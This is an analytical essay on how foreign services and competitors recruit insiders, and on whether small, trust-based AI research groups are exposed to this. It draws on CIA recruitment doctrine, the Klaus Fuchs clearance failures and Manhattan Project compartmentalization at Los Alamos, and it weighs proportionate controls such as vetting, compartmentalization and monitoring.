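# Recruitment of insiders in small, trust-based AI research groups: what espionage cases show and which controls are proportionate

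## How insiders are recruited and how small research groups decide whom to trust

An insider is a person with authorized access to an organization's people, premises, systems or information. An outside party, such as a foreign intelligence service or a competitor, recruits an insider by getting them to act for it, whether or not they know whom the work serves. Research groups have been targets at least since the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, now say they are targets too. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a securities filing in which the AI company Anthropic told investors that people were seeking jobs there under false identities, and that it expected this to continue.

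This threat is particularly difficult for small research groups. Many admit people on a colleague's word and share information freely, and both habits help them work quickly.

Until May 2023, Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) used "insider" only for people who exploit their access or intend to. It now uses the word for anyone who has, or once had, authorized access to an organization's resources or knowledge of them, because the old definition confused the whole workforce with the few people in it who do harm. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), gives nearly the same definition, and its examples include people who merely know an organization's strategy and future plans. The neutral sense suits a small research group better because all its current and former members are insiders, but almost none of them are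 spies.

### Three routes

A planted insider joins already intending to act for an outside party. Kim Philby had been working for the Soviet Union for years when he joined MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service.

Other insiders join in good faith, and an outside party recruits them later. A Chinese intelligence officer tried this with an engineer at GE Aviation, a jet-engine maker.

A volunteer offers secrets without being asked. In 1985, Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington and offered information for $50,000. Burkett's *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, recounts the case.

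Most known insiders turned after they had joined, and deliberate infiltration is less common, according to *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), a paper on what personnel security can teach people who worry about rogue AI systems. Infiltration may be undercounted, since competent plants are presumably the hardest insiders to detect. Even so, the pattern is a problem for groups that vet people only when they join, because someone who turns years later has nothing to hide at the interview.

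### The recruitment cycle

Burkett sets out the sequence that the CIA teaches its case officers, the staff who recruit and run agents abroad. It has six steps.

1. **Spotting.** Analysts or policymakers name something they want to know, and the officer looks for people who could supply it.
2. **Assessing.** The officer works out whether a person really has the access, and begins to study their motives, weaknesses and suitability.
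3. **Developing.** The officer builds a relationship, and uses it to test whether the person would respond to a first small request for information.
4. **Recruiting.** The officer asks.
5. **Training and handling.** The two meet, the officer sets tasks, and the agent reports.
6. **Handover or ending.** The agent passes to another officer, or contact stops.

Much of recruitment happens before the officer asks for anything, and from outside it looks like ordinary professional life. Burkett lists help with a visa, information about academic opportunities and advice on a minor problem as useful early favors. Each gives a reason to meet again and leaves the other person feeling indebted. The officer's first request in return can be trivial, and the classic example is an internal telephone directory. Once people have handed over one nonpublic item, they tend to want their later conduct to be consistent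 with it, which makes the next request easier. Burkett says this process need not involve blackmail.

The Office of Strategic Services, the CIA's wartime predecessor, gave its recruiters similar advice. It told them to get to know the person first, perhaps through a mutual friend, to let any concrete suggestion come from that person in the early stages, and to leave themselves a way out in case of refusal. A researcher approached this way would see a friendly contact, an invitation and some interesting conversation, and so would the researcher's colleagues. At the developing stage they may have nothing to report, because nothing improper has happened yet.

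This American account of American practice was written for officers who work abroad, and other services may differ in detail. Volunteers also skip the first half of the cycle. *The art of agent-running*, an Engelsberg Ideas article, contrasts these walk-ins with agents an officer has developed slowly, and credits that slow process with building loyalty.

### Why people agree

CIA officers have traditionally explained spying with the acronym MICE: money, ideology, compromise (or coercion) and ego.

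Money is the motive that comes to mind first, and most of the 104 captured American spies in one study that Burkett cites gave it as their only or main reason. Counterintelligence officers fear ideological agents more. Ana Montes, a senior analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba for more than 16 years and took no pay beyond her government salary. Another motive is ego, which includes the wish for recognition and often takes the form of a grievance, such as that of an officer passed over for promotion or a diplomat who feels wronged.

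CIA training discourages coercion, because a coerced agent is resentful and does only enough to avoid punishment. Other states may take a different view. Constantin reports that Anthropic warned in its filing that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure staff after they join. Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) likewise listed, among insider threats, employees whose authoritarian home countries push them into spying. An employee with family in such a country may face this pressure without having done anything wrong.

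Burkett thinks MICE is no longer useful, and his best evidence is the Ames case. Ames needed money to avoid bankruptcy and planned to deal with the Soviets only once. Victor Cherkashin, the KGB's counterintelligence chief at the embassy, paid him and made no threats. Instead, he talked about Ames's safety and asked how the KGB could protect him without knowing who might be able to tell the CIA about him. Ames then wrote down the names of nearly every CIA asset in the Soviet Union. His need for money explains why he came to the embassy, but not why he gave the KGB those names.

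Burkett proposes replacing MICE with RASCLS, six principles of influence taken from the psychologist Robert Cialdini. People repay favors (reciprocation), defer to people who seem to have standing (authority), and want what may soon be unavailable (scarcity). They try to act in line with what they have said and done (commitment and consistency), trust people who resemble them (liking), and copy what others do (social proof). Burkett also objects, on practical grounds, that an officer who believes an agent works only for money will treat a committed person as hired help and get worse information.

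MICE seems to describe what might leave a person open to an approach, while RASCLS describes how a recruiter works on them. Burkett supports RASCLS with Cialdini's experiments on everyday persuasion and with a rereading of old cases whose outcome he already knew, so the account is plausible, but nobody in the article has tested it on spies. The difference between the lists matters to a group deciding whom to admit because motives sometimes leave records. Ames earned less than $70,000 a year and bought a house for more than $500,000 in cash, which a look at his finances could have turned up. Montes's finances would have shown nothing similar. Influence of the sort Cherkashin used leaves no record in a person's history, and it may not have begun when the person is hired.

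### How informal vetting works

Informal vetting means deciding whom to trust by referral, reputation, shared background or a colleague's word. Typically, a member of the group suggests someone they have worked with, and that member or another vouches for the candidate, putting their own reputation at risk. If the candidate comes from the same university laboratory, fellowship or cause, members assume that the candidate shares their goals. They also rely on the candidate's papers and code, and on what others in the field say. Often nobody writes down what they checked, and after some months the newcomer starts suggesting candidates too.

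AI safety groups, the small organizations that evaluate AI models or research their safety, work in conditions that favor this. The clearest example is Constellation, a nonprofit research center in Berkeley, California. According to its 2025 job advertisement, *Site Operations Lead*, over 100 people a week used its shared workspace, coming from dozens of organizations across nonprofits, academia, industry and government. By 2026, Constellation's *Program Coordinator (UX)* put the number of people at over 200. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, a visitor's account from December 2025, gives a lower count of organizations, with fifteen to twenty working on safety. Constellation's website says that ongoing access goes to established people and organizations "in our network".

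Newcomers can enter through fellowships. Constellation runs one, Astra, that pairs emerging researchers with senior advisors, and another that brings full-time safety researchers to Berkeley for three to six months. Past participants have gone on to the evaluation group METR, Redwood Research, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and government institutes. According to a biography published by Constellation, one staff member completed a research training program, worked with that program's mentors at Anthropic, became an Astra fellow and then joined Constellation's staff. Constellation also welcomes frontier lab staff who are interested in safety to events it hosts.

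None of this implies that Constellation or its tenants skip formal checks, and the arrangement has merits. Its stated purpose is to let relationships develop over time and to foster trust and shared insight. A senior researcher also learns far more about someone from several months of working together than from an interview.

Martin and Mercer use a common model that divides trustworthiness into competence, consistency, integrity and benign intentions. Colleagues are excellent judges of competence, and they can see consistency because they know who delivers what they promised. They see some of a person's integrity, for instance in how the person shares credit or reports a failed experiment. They mostly infer intentions from the other three, but this inference is weak because a spy has every reason to be good at the job. Burkett points out that agents must keep performing in the posts that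 give them access. Philby and Montes both won repeated promotions while betraying their employers.

Sharing an office will seldom reveal a colleague's debts, hidden loyalty or a threat to a relative. Recommendations also go out of date, since each reflects what one person believed at one time. They are easy to overcount as well. If five people recommend a candidate and four of them know the candidate through the fifth, the group may think it has five observations when it has one. Recruiters are also trained to produce the signals that reassure a group, such as a mutual friend, common interests and a similar outlook.

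Colleagues often notice that something is wrong but say nothing, so an early mistake about whom to trust can go uncorrected. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024), written for US government agencies, draws on espionage cases in which coworkers disclosed their suspicions only after an arrest. Some had thought the matter too small or had not understood what they saw; others did not know how to report it or did not want to be a "snitch". The reluctance to be a "snitch" is probably stronger in a group of fifteen friends than in a government department, because reporting someone also calls into question the judgment of whoever vouched for them.

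There is little evidence on how seriously small AI organizations take these risks, and it is somewhat old. John Carlin, a former US Justice Department official who had advised smaller AI companies, told Axios in 2024 that some of them "just haven't thought about it at all". Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies, told The Washington Times (2024) that security was "far lower" at smaller labs than at the largest ones. Both were talking about companies that build AI, not nonprofit safety groups.

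### What an AI insider could take

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) puts their commercial value at potentially billions of dollars. A thief could also run the model without the developer's safeguards, and would face none of the legal or commercial pressure that pushes companies to deploy models safely (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). According to the same report, there was no known case of confirmed, publicly documented weight theft as of December 2025.

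Training methods come next. These are the code, settings and research notes that explain how a lab gets its results. Stolen code, unlike a stolen chip design, can be used without a factory, and Andrew Grotto, a former White House cyber official, told Axios that a thief can put it to new use "pretty rapidly". Access inside a lab can be broad. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports, citing former staff and others, that OpenAI kept most of its code in one repository, where anyone with access to the code could see the details of projects unrelated to their own work. The amount of code may once have deterred a thief, but AI agents can now search it. OpenAI replied that it holds much of its most sensitive work separately under strict controls, and that the shared repository does not contain model weights.

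A safety group may well have access to a frontier lab's unreleased models, though it will seldom hold the lab's weights. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) treats misuse of access to such models by employees or contractors as a separate threat from theft. Safety groups also hold evaluation results, which can show where a model's safeguards fail, and they hear about release dates, partnerships and who is about to leave.

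An insider can remember plans and pass them on without taking a file, but would have to copy a model's weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte, and nobody can memorize any useful part of it.

| | Copied in a file | Carried in memory |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The whole model, ready to run | Almost nothing |
| Training methods | Code, settings, research notes | The main design choices, and which ideas failed |
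| Access to unreleased models | Login credentials, saved outputs | How the model behaves and what it can do |
| Evaluation results | Full transcripts and scores | The main findings and the worst weaknesses |
| Plans | Documents and calendars | Nearly everything of value |

Three kinds of control apply to these losses. Formal vetting means documented checks of a person's identity, history, finances and contacts, before or during their access, though Martin and Mercer caution that many established practices in personnel security have little empirical evidence to support them. Compartmentalization restricts each person to the information their work requires, which limits both what they can remember and what they can copy. Monitoring means recording and reviewing what people with access do with systems, files and premises, and it is much more likely to detect someone transferring a terabyte of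 data than someone disclosing information in conversation.

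## Klaus Fuchs: cleared because his colleagues needed him, 1941–1950

Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist who worked on the British and American atomic bomb projects and passed their secrets to the Soviet Union for about seven years. MI5, Britain's domestic security service, considered his case before he joined the British project, before he left for the United States, and again after he came home. All three times, he kept his access even though MI5 held a report that he had been a Communist.

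### A refugee and a volunteer

Fuchs joined the German Communist Party in 1932 as a student in Kiel. He went into hiding when the Nazis took power and reached Britain in September 1933. He took a doctorate at Bristol under Nevill Mott, then moved to Edinburgh to work for Max Born, himself a refugee from Germany. In 1940 Britain interned him along with most other German nationals and sent him to a camp in Canada. Born lobbied for his release, and by January 1941 he was back in Edinburgh.

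That spring Rudolf Peierls asked Fuchs to come to Birmingham. Peierls, another refugee, had co-written the 1940 memorandum that led to Britain's bomb project, and he needed a theorist to work with. Fuchs later said he had accepted without knowing what the work was. He lodged with the Peierls family.

When he found out, he decided to inform the Soviet Union and approached Jürgen Kuczynski, a German Communist living in London, who put him in touch with Soviet military intelligence. The date is uncertain. Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs* quotes a Soviet document that puts his recruitment in August 1941, while The National Archives' *Emil Julius Klaus FUCHS*, a catalog entry for his MI5 file, dates his offer to 1942. Either way, he volunteered. He took only small sums, which the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a staff study for the US Congress, did not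 consider an important inducement.

When MI5 first vetted Fuchs for secret work, he had probably not yet spied for anyone, so it could have found only his politics.

### 1941: joining the British project

MI5 already had a report that Fuchs had joined the Communist Party and spoken for it in election campaigns. The German consul in Bristol had given it to the local chief constable in 1934. The report was true, but it came from the Gestapo, the Nazi secret police, and British officials thought it biased. Prime Minister Clement Attlee told Parliament in 1950 that officials had looked into the report and found no support for it. Reynolds (2003), in *How atom spy slipped security net*, a BBC account of MI5's released files, found no evidence that anyone had examined it.

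When Peierls wanted to hire Fuchs, MI5 asked the chief constable of Birmingham whether Fuchs had attracted notice for his political activities or associates. The chief constable replied that he had not, that Peierls vouched for him, and that Fuchs had promised to take only a "passive" interest in politics. Most of the favorable evidence therefore came from Fuchs himself and the man who wanted to hire him. *‘What did you do to them Klaus?’* (Kassimeris and Price, 2023), a study of the case's effect on British scientists, confirms from the files that MI5 had concerns about Fuchs when it cleared him.

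Officials at first told Peierls that he could hire Fuchs but could not tell him what the project was about. Peierls replied that a theorist who did not know the aim was of no use to him and that there was "no half-way house" (quoted by Spartacus Educational), and the officials gave way.

According to Coldspur's *The Mysterious Affair at Peierls (Part 2)*, a long and hostile essay by an independent researcher, Fuchs's employer, the Ministry of Aircraft Production, was in a hurry and admitted that it had no qualms about hiring a Communist. Fuchs started in May 1941 and received full clearance some months later. The Americans had no part in this decision, since Britain and the United States did not agree to pool their work until 1943.

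### 1943: the transfer to the United States

Two years later MI5 knew slightly more from an informant, who had reported that Fuchs took part in "the usual propagandist activities" without being prominent in them, and that people thought him a decent fellow. Daphne Bosanquet, one of the MI5 officers on the case, wanted to leave him where he was because he had held his job for some years "without apparently causing any trouble". She also thought he was unlikely to be in close touch with anyone of interest. Reynolds found that this opinion rested on a two-week check of Fuchs's mail.

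Such a check had little chance of working. Fuchs met his Soviet contacts in person every two or three months, and at each meeting they told him where to go for the next, so they did not need letters.

Another officer, A. d'Arcy Hughes, agreed that Fuchs was unlikely to cause trouble but wrote that he "might well be expected to be passing information to undesirable quarters". His colleagues overruled him. A Major Garrett argued that Fuchs would be less of a risk in America, where he would find it hard to contact Communists, but Fuchs met a Soviet courier in New York within months of arriving.

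People on the project badly wanted Fuchs's help. The British had dropped plans for their own plant to separate uranium isotopes by gaseous diffusion, and the Americans were building one. The method forces uranium gas through many stages of porous barriers, which the lighter uranium-235 crosses slightly faster. Manson Benedict, who led process development at the American design company, later called one of Fuchs's papers on controlling such a plant outstanding.

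Britain gave the Americans a written assurance that Fuchs was loyal. The Manhattan Project's security staff did not ask what it was based on because, as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy explained, the United Kingdom was a sovereign nation. Britain did not volunteer the basis for it. In 1944, when Fuchs was already in the United States, Garrett wrote that it "would not appear desirable to mention his proclivities" to the authorities there.

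After that, the American controls worked as designed but did not keep Fuchs out. Karl Cohen, who directed the theoretical work on diffusion at Columbia University, recalled that British visitors needed passes listing whom they could meet, what they could discuss and when. Fuchs qualified for these passes because he was an accredited member of the British mission.

### 1946–1947: the review at Harwell

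Fuchs returned to Britain in mid-1946 to join Harwell, the country's new atomic research laboratory, and soon headed its theoretical physics division. By then, a Soviet cipher clerk had defected in Canada and exposed Alan Nunn May, a British physicist on the atomic project, and MI5 was rechecking its records on physicists who were foreign-born or on the far left.

Michael Serpell of MI5 took up d'Arcy Hughes's point, writing that Fuchs's political quietness "does not in the least alleviate the danger to security". Roger Hollis, who later became head of MI5, saw nothing to persuade him that Fuchs was likely to be a spy. Harwell's security officer, Henry Arnold, also reported doubts in late 1946, and MI5 put Fuchs under surveillance for several months from January 1947. According to Kassimeris and Price, it found nothing because Fuchs had temporarily stopped meeting the Soviets.

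He kept his post, and by then he was assigning jobs, judging applicants' qualifications and choosing people for promotion. In spring 1948 Harwell dismissed three junior researchers over Communist connections that Arnold's inquiries had turned up, while Fuchs went on running a division.

The Americans continued to rely on Britain's word. In November 1947 Fuchs attended a conference in Washington about which wartime secrets the allies could release. He also spent 70 minutes at the Argonne laboratory near Chicago, where officials had cleared him for unclassified subjects only. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy printed the letters from American scientists describing the trip, and they contain no hint of a British warning.

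There may have been one more missed lead. Fuchs's name was in a notebook among the Canadian spy papers, according to Time's *SPIES*, and nobody saw its significance for years. Whether Canada alerted London is disputed. Attlee told the House of Commons in March 1950 that Canada had sent no warning about Fuchs in 1946 (Hansard, 1950), but in May members of Parliament were still asking why nobody had acted on one.

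### How a known warning lost its force

Reynolds concluded from the files that MI5 and the police had used the wrong test. They kept asking whether Fuchs was politically active in Britain, but a former Communist who had lost interest in politics and a careful Soviet agent would both have been inactive. Fuchs also followed security rules scrupulously and guarded his language around people without clearance, which was again consistent with either explanation.

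Later clearances also relied on earlier ones. MI5 let Fuchs start in 1941 on Peierls's word. By 1943 he had caused no trouble, which was a reason to let him continue, and Britain relied on that when it assured the Americans about him. At Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, he earned the reputation that got him appointed a division head at Harwell. None of these checks settled the original question of whether he could be trusted, although Attlee argued in 1950 that officials had made all the proper inquiries at every move.

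Anyone who objected to Fuchs had only a suspicion to offer, while everyone on the project would have immediately noticed the loss of a first-rate theorist. His colleagues' esteem was deserved. Hans Bethe, his superior at Los Alamos, called him one of the most valuable men in the division and said after the arrest that, if he was a spy, "he played his role absolutely perfectly".

Like the physicists, Britain's prewar diplomats trusted their colleagues, and Soviet intelligence had sources among them too. In *The Foreign Office ‘Thought Police’*, Lomas and Murphy quote a former diplomat's recollection that the diplomatic service had "the compactness of family" and saw no need for security within its ranks.

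Some writers look for darker motives behind Fuchs's clearance. Hollis later came under suspicion, which has affected how people read his defense of Fuchs, though Reynolds notes that he was far from alone in defending him. Coldspur argues that Moscow had a hold over Peierls through his Russian wife's family, that Peierls preferred to recruit Communist sympathizers, and that MI5's leaders lied to Attlee to protect the service. The argument about Peierls relies heavily on gaps and contradictions in what he wrote over 35 years, which could reflect embarrassment rather than disloyalty. MI5 investigated Peierls repeatedly and concluded that there was no substantial doubt about his loyalty. The reasons MI5 officers recorded at the time for clearing Fuchs were poor, but they are enough to explain the decision.

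### The case for the wartime decision

In 1941 Britain feared that Germany would build the bomb first. Peierls recalled that most competent theorists already had important war work. Radar research had taken many physicists but was too secret for German-born scientists to join. That left refugees available for atomic research, which at first seemed less urgent.

A rule against left-wing refugees would have excluded many potential recruits. Communists had been among the most active opponents of the Nazis in Germany, so many of those who had to flee had a Communist past. In 1941 that past was also good evidence that a man would not help Hitler, and from June of that year the Soviet Union was Britain's ally. Accounts differ on whether Fuchs's politics counted in his favor when a tribunal considered him at the start of the war. Born's reference described him as a former Social Democrat, but the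 writer Rebecca West claimed that the tribunal took his Communist Party membership as proof that he was anti-Nazi.

Fuchs also did the work he was brought in to do. The Joint Committee found that American scientists were almost unanimous that they could not have built the bomb in the time available without their British and Canadian colleagues. The committee thought wartime urgency was probably the biggest single reason for the security failures.

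This is a better defence of hiring Fuchs than of what followed. Britain could have employed him and watched him properly, or told the Americans what it knew and let them decide. Britain also treated similar people differently. Herbert Fröhlich, a refugee physicist at Bristol who had also been interned, was not allowed to work on fission, according to a biography that Coldspur cites. By 1946 the war was over, the Soviet Union was no longer an ally, and Nunn May had shown that a physicist with Communist beliefs might act on them.

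### What the Soviet Union gained

Fuchs could report the size and number of stages in the American plant, its temperatures and pressures, and the types of barrier under development from his work on the diffusion project. Benedict thought this would have saved the Soviets years of work. Cohen added that British theorists, unlike the Americans, worked on every part of the bomb project, so Fuchs had an overall picture by the end of 1943. He was one of several spies at Los Alamos, where he worked on implosion, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core until it detonates. He also knew the early ideas for a hydrogen bomb.

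| Who estimated | Whose spying | Time saved on the Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Leslie Groves, military head of the Manhattan Project | Fuchs alone | About 1 year |
| J. Robert Oppenheimer, wartime director of Los Alamos | Fuchs alone | Up to 1 year |
| Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission | Fuchs alone | 1 to 2 years |
| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy | Fuchs and three others | At least 18 months |

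Dean gave his figure in a November 1950 interview, reported in *GREAT HELP GIVEN RUSSIA BY BRITISH SPY*. None of these people had access to Soviet records, so they reasoned from what Fuchs had been able to see. The committee, for instance, asked how far ahead the American project would have been if it had started with the same information. Historians have since settled on a similar range of one to two years. They are less sure how much he helped with the hydrogen bomb. The design Fuchs knew needed far more tritium than anyone could make, but some recent research credits him with a significant contribution to the Soviet program.

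### Exposure and confession

American codebreakers, not vetting, caught Fuchs, through a program called Venona that decrypted Soviet intelligence cables. A June 1944 cable mentioned a report, MSN-12, from a source code-named REST. The British mission in New York produced the MSN papers, and Fuchs had written number 12. In a cable that November, Soviet intelligence reported that the source, now code-named CHARLES, was at "Camp 2" (Los Alamos) and had flown to Chicago and telephoned his sister.

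MI5's two main suspects in the summer of 1949 were Fuchs and Peierls, and it tapped both men's telephones and opened their mail. It settled on Fuchs because he had made the trip to Chicago, while Peierls had stayed at Los Alamos. Fuchs also had a sister in Massachusetts.

The cables were too secret to use in court, and months of surveillance produced no other evidence. Harwell promoted Fuchs so that he would not guess he was under investigation. Fuchs then gave MI5 an opening to question him by telling the authorities himself that his father was about to take a post in the Soviet zone of Germany. He confessed in January 1950, after several interviews with MI5's interrogator, William Skardon. He said that he had kept his friendships and his spying in separate compartments of his mind, and that he had come to doubt Soviet policy after the war.

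Police arrested Fuchs on February 2, 1950. He pleaded guilty, and on March 1, after a trial of less than two hours, the judge sentenced him to 14 years in prison, the maximum (History Today, *Atom Spy Klaus Fuchs Jailed*). The conviction rested solely on his confession, according to The National Archives. He served nine years and then moved to East Germany.

Fuchs's arrest halted talks on atomic cooperation between Britain, the United States and Canada, according to *What's the Context?* (2020), by the British government's historians. On the day the news broke, MI5 sought warrants to intercept several atomic scientists' communications, and it watched his closest colleagues for years. Genia Peierls wrote to him in prison that other scientists' friends would now suspect them, "because if you could, why not they". In 1957 the United States barred her husband from seeing its classified information,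 and he gave up his consultancy at Harwell.

### Would positive vetting have caught him?

The British government needed to show Washington that its security had improved, so it introduced positive vetting for people in atomic work. Previously, officials mainly checked whether MI5's records held anything against a person. Positive vetting required them to investigate candidates through a questionnaire, referees and interviews with people who had known them.

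Interviews with people who knew Fuchs would have turned up evidence of his communism. Born wrote later that Fuchs "never concealed the fact that he was a communist" and had passionately sided with Russia when it attacked Finland in 1939. Mott remembered him playing the prosecutor with "a cold venom" when a Bristol society acted out the Soviet treason trials. Herbert Skinner had known him at Bristol and then worked with him at Harwell. In 1950 Skinner criticized MI5 to Skardon for employing Fuchs, who he said had clearly been a Communist in the 1930s. Skardon replied that MI5 was "not psychic" and relied on senior staff to report their objections, which Skinner had never done.

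All of these statements date from after the arrest, when the witnesses no longer had a valuable colleague to protect, and the witnesses disagreed. Born recalled Mott saying that he had sent Fuchs away for spreading Communist propaganda among the students, which Mott denied. Peierls, the obvious person to ask about Fuchs, said that Fuchs had seemed only a little to the left of his friends. In a March 1950 memorandum, he argued that discovering Fuchs's real loyalty would have taken "a depth of human insight that is very hard to achieve".

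Peierls was probably right that no interviewer would have discovered Fuchs's spying. But an interviewer could have confirmed his Communist past, and the effect would have depended on who was deciding. In 1941 that information would have gone to a ministry already willing to hire a Communist. In 1946 it would probably have kept Fuchs out of Harwell. That would have been too late to protect the wartime secrets, but in time to stop three more years of leaks. Rejecting people for Communist sympathies would also have excluded many other scientists whom Britain had cleared during the war, only a handful of whom are known to have spied.

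## Los Alamos: volunteers, relatives and the limits of compartmentalization, 1942–1954

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project for the US Army, intended Los Alamos to be the project's most secure site. The laboratory had fences, censors and military police. But Fuchs spied there from 1944 to 1946, and at least three Americans at the laboratory also passed secrets to the Soviet Union. Another American, trained by Soviet military intelligence, worked at the project's plants in Tennessee and Ohio. Project security caught none of them during the war.

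### Groves's rules

Groves called compartmentalization "the very heart of security". The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a US government history, describes how extensively the Army applied it. Managers organized workers into small teams that could neither inspect nor discuss each other's work. They divided plant blueprints so that each person saw as little of the whole as possible, and split orders for raw materials among several suppliers. Workers at one uranium plant received a plausible but false account of what it made.

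Written agreements governed what information the sites could share. In June 1943 Groves negotiated one between Los Alamos and the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which was developing reactors to make plutonium. It named the people who could exchange information and ruled out some subjects, including production reactors and timetables. To discuss the most sensitive questions, J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, or a designated group leader had to travel to Chicago.

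Everyone on the project also needed a security clearance. Investigators looked more closely at people whose files contained little information or raised concerns, such as scientists who had recently arrived from abroad. But Groves put speed first and weighed each person's risk against their usefulness.

Groves made the same trade-off with Oppenheimer. Oppenheimer's wife, brother and sister-in-law had all been Communists, and he had given money to Communist-backed causes until 1942. In June 1943 Boris Pash, an Army counterintelligence officer, reported that Oppenheimer "may still be connected with the Communist Party". Groves ordered his clearance the next month anyway, because he was "absolutely essential to the project". Groves later admitted that no agency responsible only for security would have cleared him.

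Groves was right about Oppenheimer, but British officials had reasoned in much the same way about Fuchs and were wrong. Groves, unlike the British, studied the evidence himself instead of relying on an earlier clearance. The Army also kept watching Oppenheimer after he got the job, which the British had not done with Fuchs. Pash had suggested giving Oppenheimer bodyguards who would also monitor him.

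Los Alamos added physical barriers and censorship. A fence more than nine feet high, with an alarm and floodlights, enclosed the technical area, and a second fence enclosed the whole community, according to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*. Censors read private mail from December 1943. At first, residents could leave the area only in emergencies, and Army agents kept watch in nearby towns. The scientists were careless in small ways, and night patrols collected about 30 documents a week that had not been locked away.

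At other sites, investigators did find spies. In 1943 they discovered that employees of the Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley, California, were passing information through local Communists to the Soviet vice consul in San Francisco. In 1944 the FBI found that a Soviet agent, Arthur Adams, had sources at the Chicago laboratory. Both laboratories dismissed the suspects, and the Army drafted some of them into harmless posts. One man took secret papers to his posting in northern Canada, where security officers recovered them from his baggage. The MIT Press Reader's *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy* recounts that Adams later escaped to the Soviet Union and that his source Clarence Hiskey never faced charges.

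The Berkeley spies had used party officials and a diplomat, the kind of people the FBI was already likely to be watching. The Los Alamos spies used couriers who seem to have attracted no such attention.

### The colloquium

Groves wanted to put the Los Alamos scientists in uniform, but he gave way when many of the people Oppenheimer was trying to recruit objected. Oppenheimer accepted tight controls between the laboratory and the outside world, but insisted that scientists be able to talk freely inside the laboratory.

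Under the rules he had set out by June 1943, people could read a document if it would help them do their jobs better or keep secrets more easily. He did not regulate conversation, though he urged everyone to think before speaking. The laboratory also started a technical colloquium, which soon met every week.

Groves complained that the colloquium covered too much of the overall project. Oppenheimer replied that it was good for morale, and they compromised by admitting scientists but not technicians. Groves still banned discussion of production schedules, although Los Alamos needed them, and of engineering details from Chicago and Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that enriched uranium.

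Oppenheimer thought these exchanges were essential for solving difficult problems, according to the Nuclear Museum. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that the project could have had enough uranium-235 for a bomb 18 months earlier, but nobody "put two and two together" because the facts were in different compartments. Another physicist, Edward Condon, left Los Alamos after a month, saying that the security policy meant working "with three hands tied behind your back".

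Groves believed the opposite, that compartmentalization made people more efficient by keeping them to their own work. Neither claim can be tested, and Szilard's figure of 18 months is a guess by someone who hated the system. But people with less of a grievance had similar worries. Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, wanted more senior people to be exempt from the rules, and Groves's scientific adviser thought the agreement between Chicago and Los Alamos might prove too strict. James Franck, a physicist who accepted after the war that the secrecy had been necessary, said the project had lost talent and "precious time" because of it.

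The colloquium also made each scientist's clearance more valuable to a spy. Someone on a small team at another site might learn about one process, but a scientist at Los Alamos could hear every week about work throughout the laboratory. The distinction between scientists and technicians showed only who could use the information, not who would protect it, and both Fuchs and Theodore Hall were scientists.

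### Theodore Hall, a volunteer

Hall was an 18-year-old physics student at Harvard when the Manhattan Project hired him. One of his tutors, the physicist John Van Vleck, arranged the job, according to Spartacus Educational's *Theodore Hall*. Hall needed a clearance like everyone else, but an 18-year-old has little history to check. His membership in the John Reed Society, a left-wing student group, did not keep him out.

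Hall reached Los Alamos in January 1944 and learned there that he would be helping to build an atomic bomb, according to The Nation. He had told only his roommate, Saville Sax, about the job. The two had already discussed their concern that the United States was leaving the Soviet Union out. By that summer the German army was retreating, and Hall began to think the bomb's real target would be the Soviet Union. He later said he had feared an American monopoly on atomic weapons, especially if a fascist government came to power in the United States.

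In October 1944, while Hall was on leave in New York, he and Sax looked for a Soviet representative who would take his information. Sax then acted as Hall's courier.

A more thorough interview at Harvard would have shown that Hall was a left-wing teenager who did not yet know what he would be working on. He decided to spy months after he arrived at Los Alamos, and Sax, the friend best placed to notice the change in him, was helping him spy.

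The FBI began pursuing Hall in April 1950, after codebreakers found his name in a Soviet cable. The government did not want to reveal the cables in court, and neither Hall nor Sax confessed, so prosecutors never charged them. The public learned about Hall in the mid-1990s, when the government released the decoded messages. By then he was 70 and living in Britain, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Files Reveal Extent of Soviet Infiltration*.

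### David Greenglass, recruited by his family

The Army drafted David Greenglass, a machinist, and sent him to Los Alamos in August 1944. He and his wife, Ruth, had both belonged to the Young Communist League, but the clearance process did not stop him.

His sister Ethel had married Julius Rosenberg, an engineer who was already running a group of Soviet sources. Rosenberg asked Ruth to find out whether her husband would help, and she asked him when she visited Albuquerque that November. Greenglass agreed. He gave Rosenberg sketches while on leave in January 1945 and gave more to a courier, Harry Gold, in June.

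Rosenberg could skip most of the recruitment cycle because he already knew Greenglass's politics and had his trust. The security system had almost no chance of detecting the approach, because Greenglass's wife made it in person during a visit and censors could only read the couple's letters.

Rosenberg found other sources among former classmates. *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019) traces many of his friends to the Communist movement at the City College of New York. One of them, Morton Sobell, stood trial with the Rosenbergs, and another, William Perl, was convicted of perjury. Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant, two engineers in the same circle, disappeared and were identified decades later, living in the Soviet Union under false names.

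Rosenberg chose people much as a small research group does, by shared background and long acquaintance. This suited him because he had known some of them as students, when they had no secrets to pass on and less reason to hide their opinions. An employer could not have treated the college they attended as a warning sign, since most of its students never spied.

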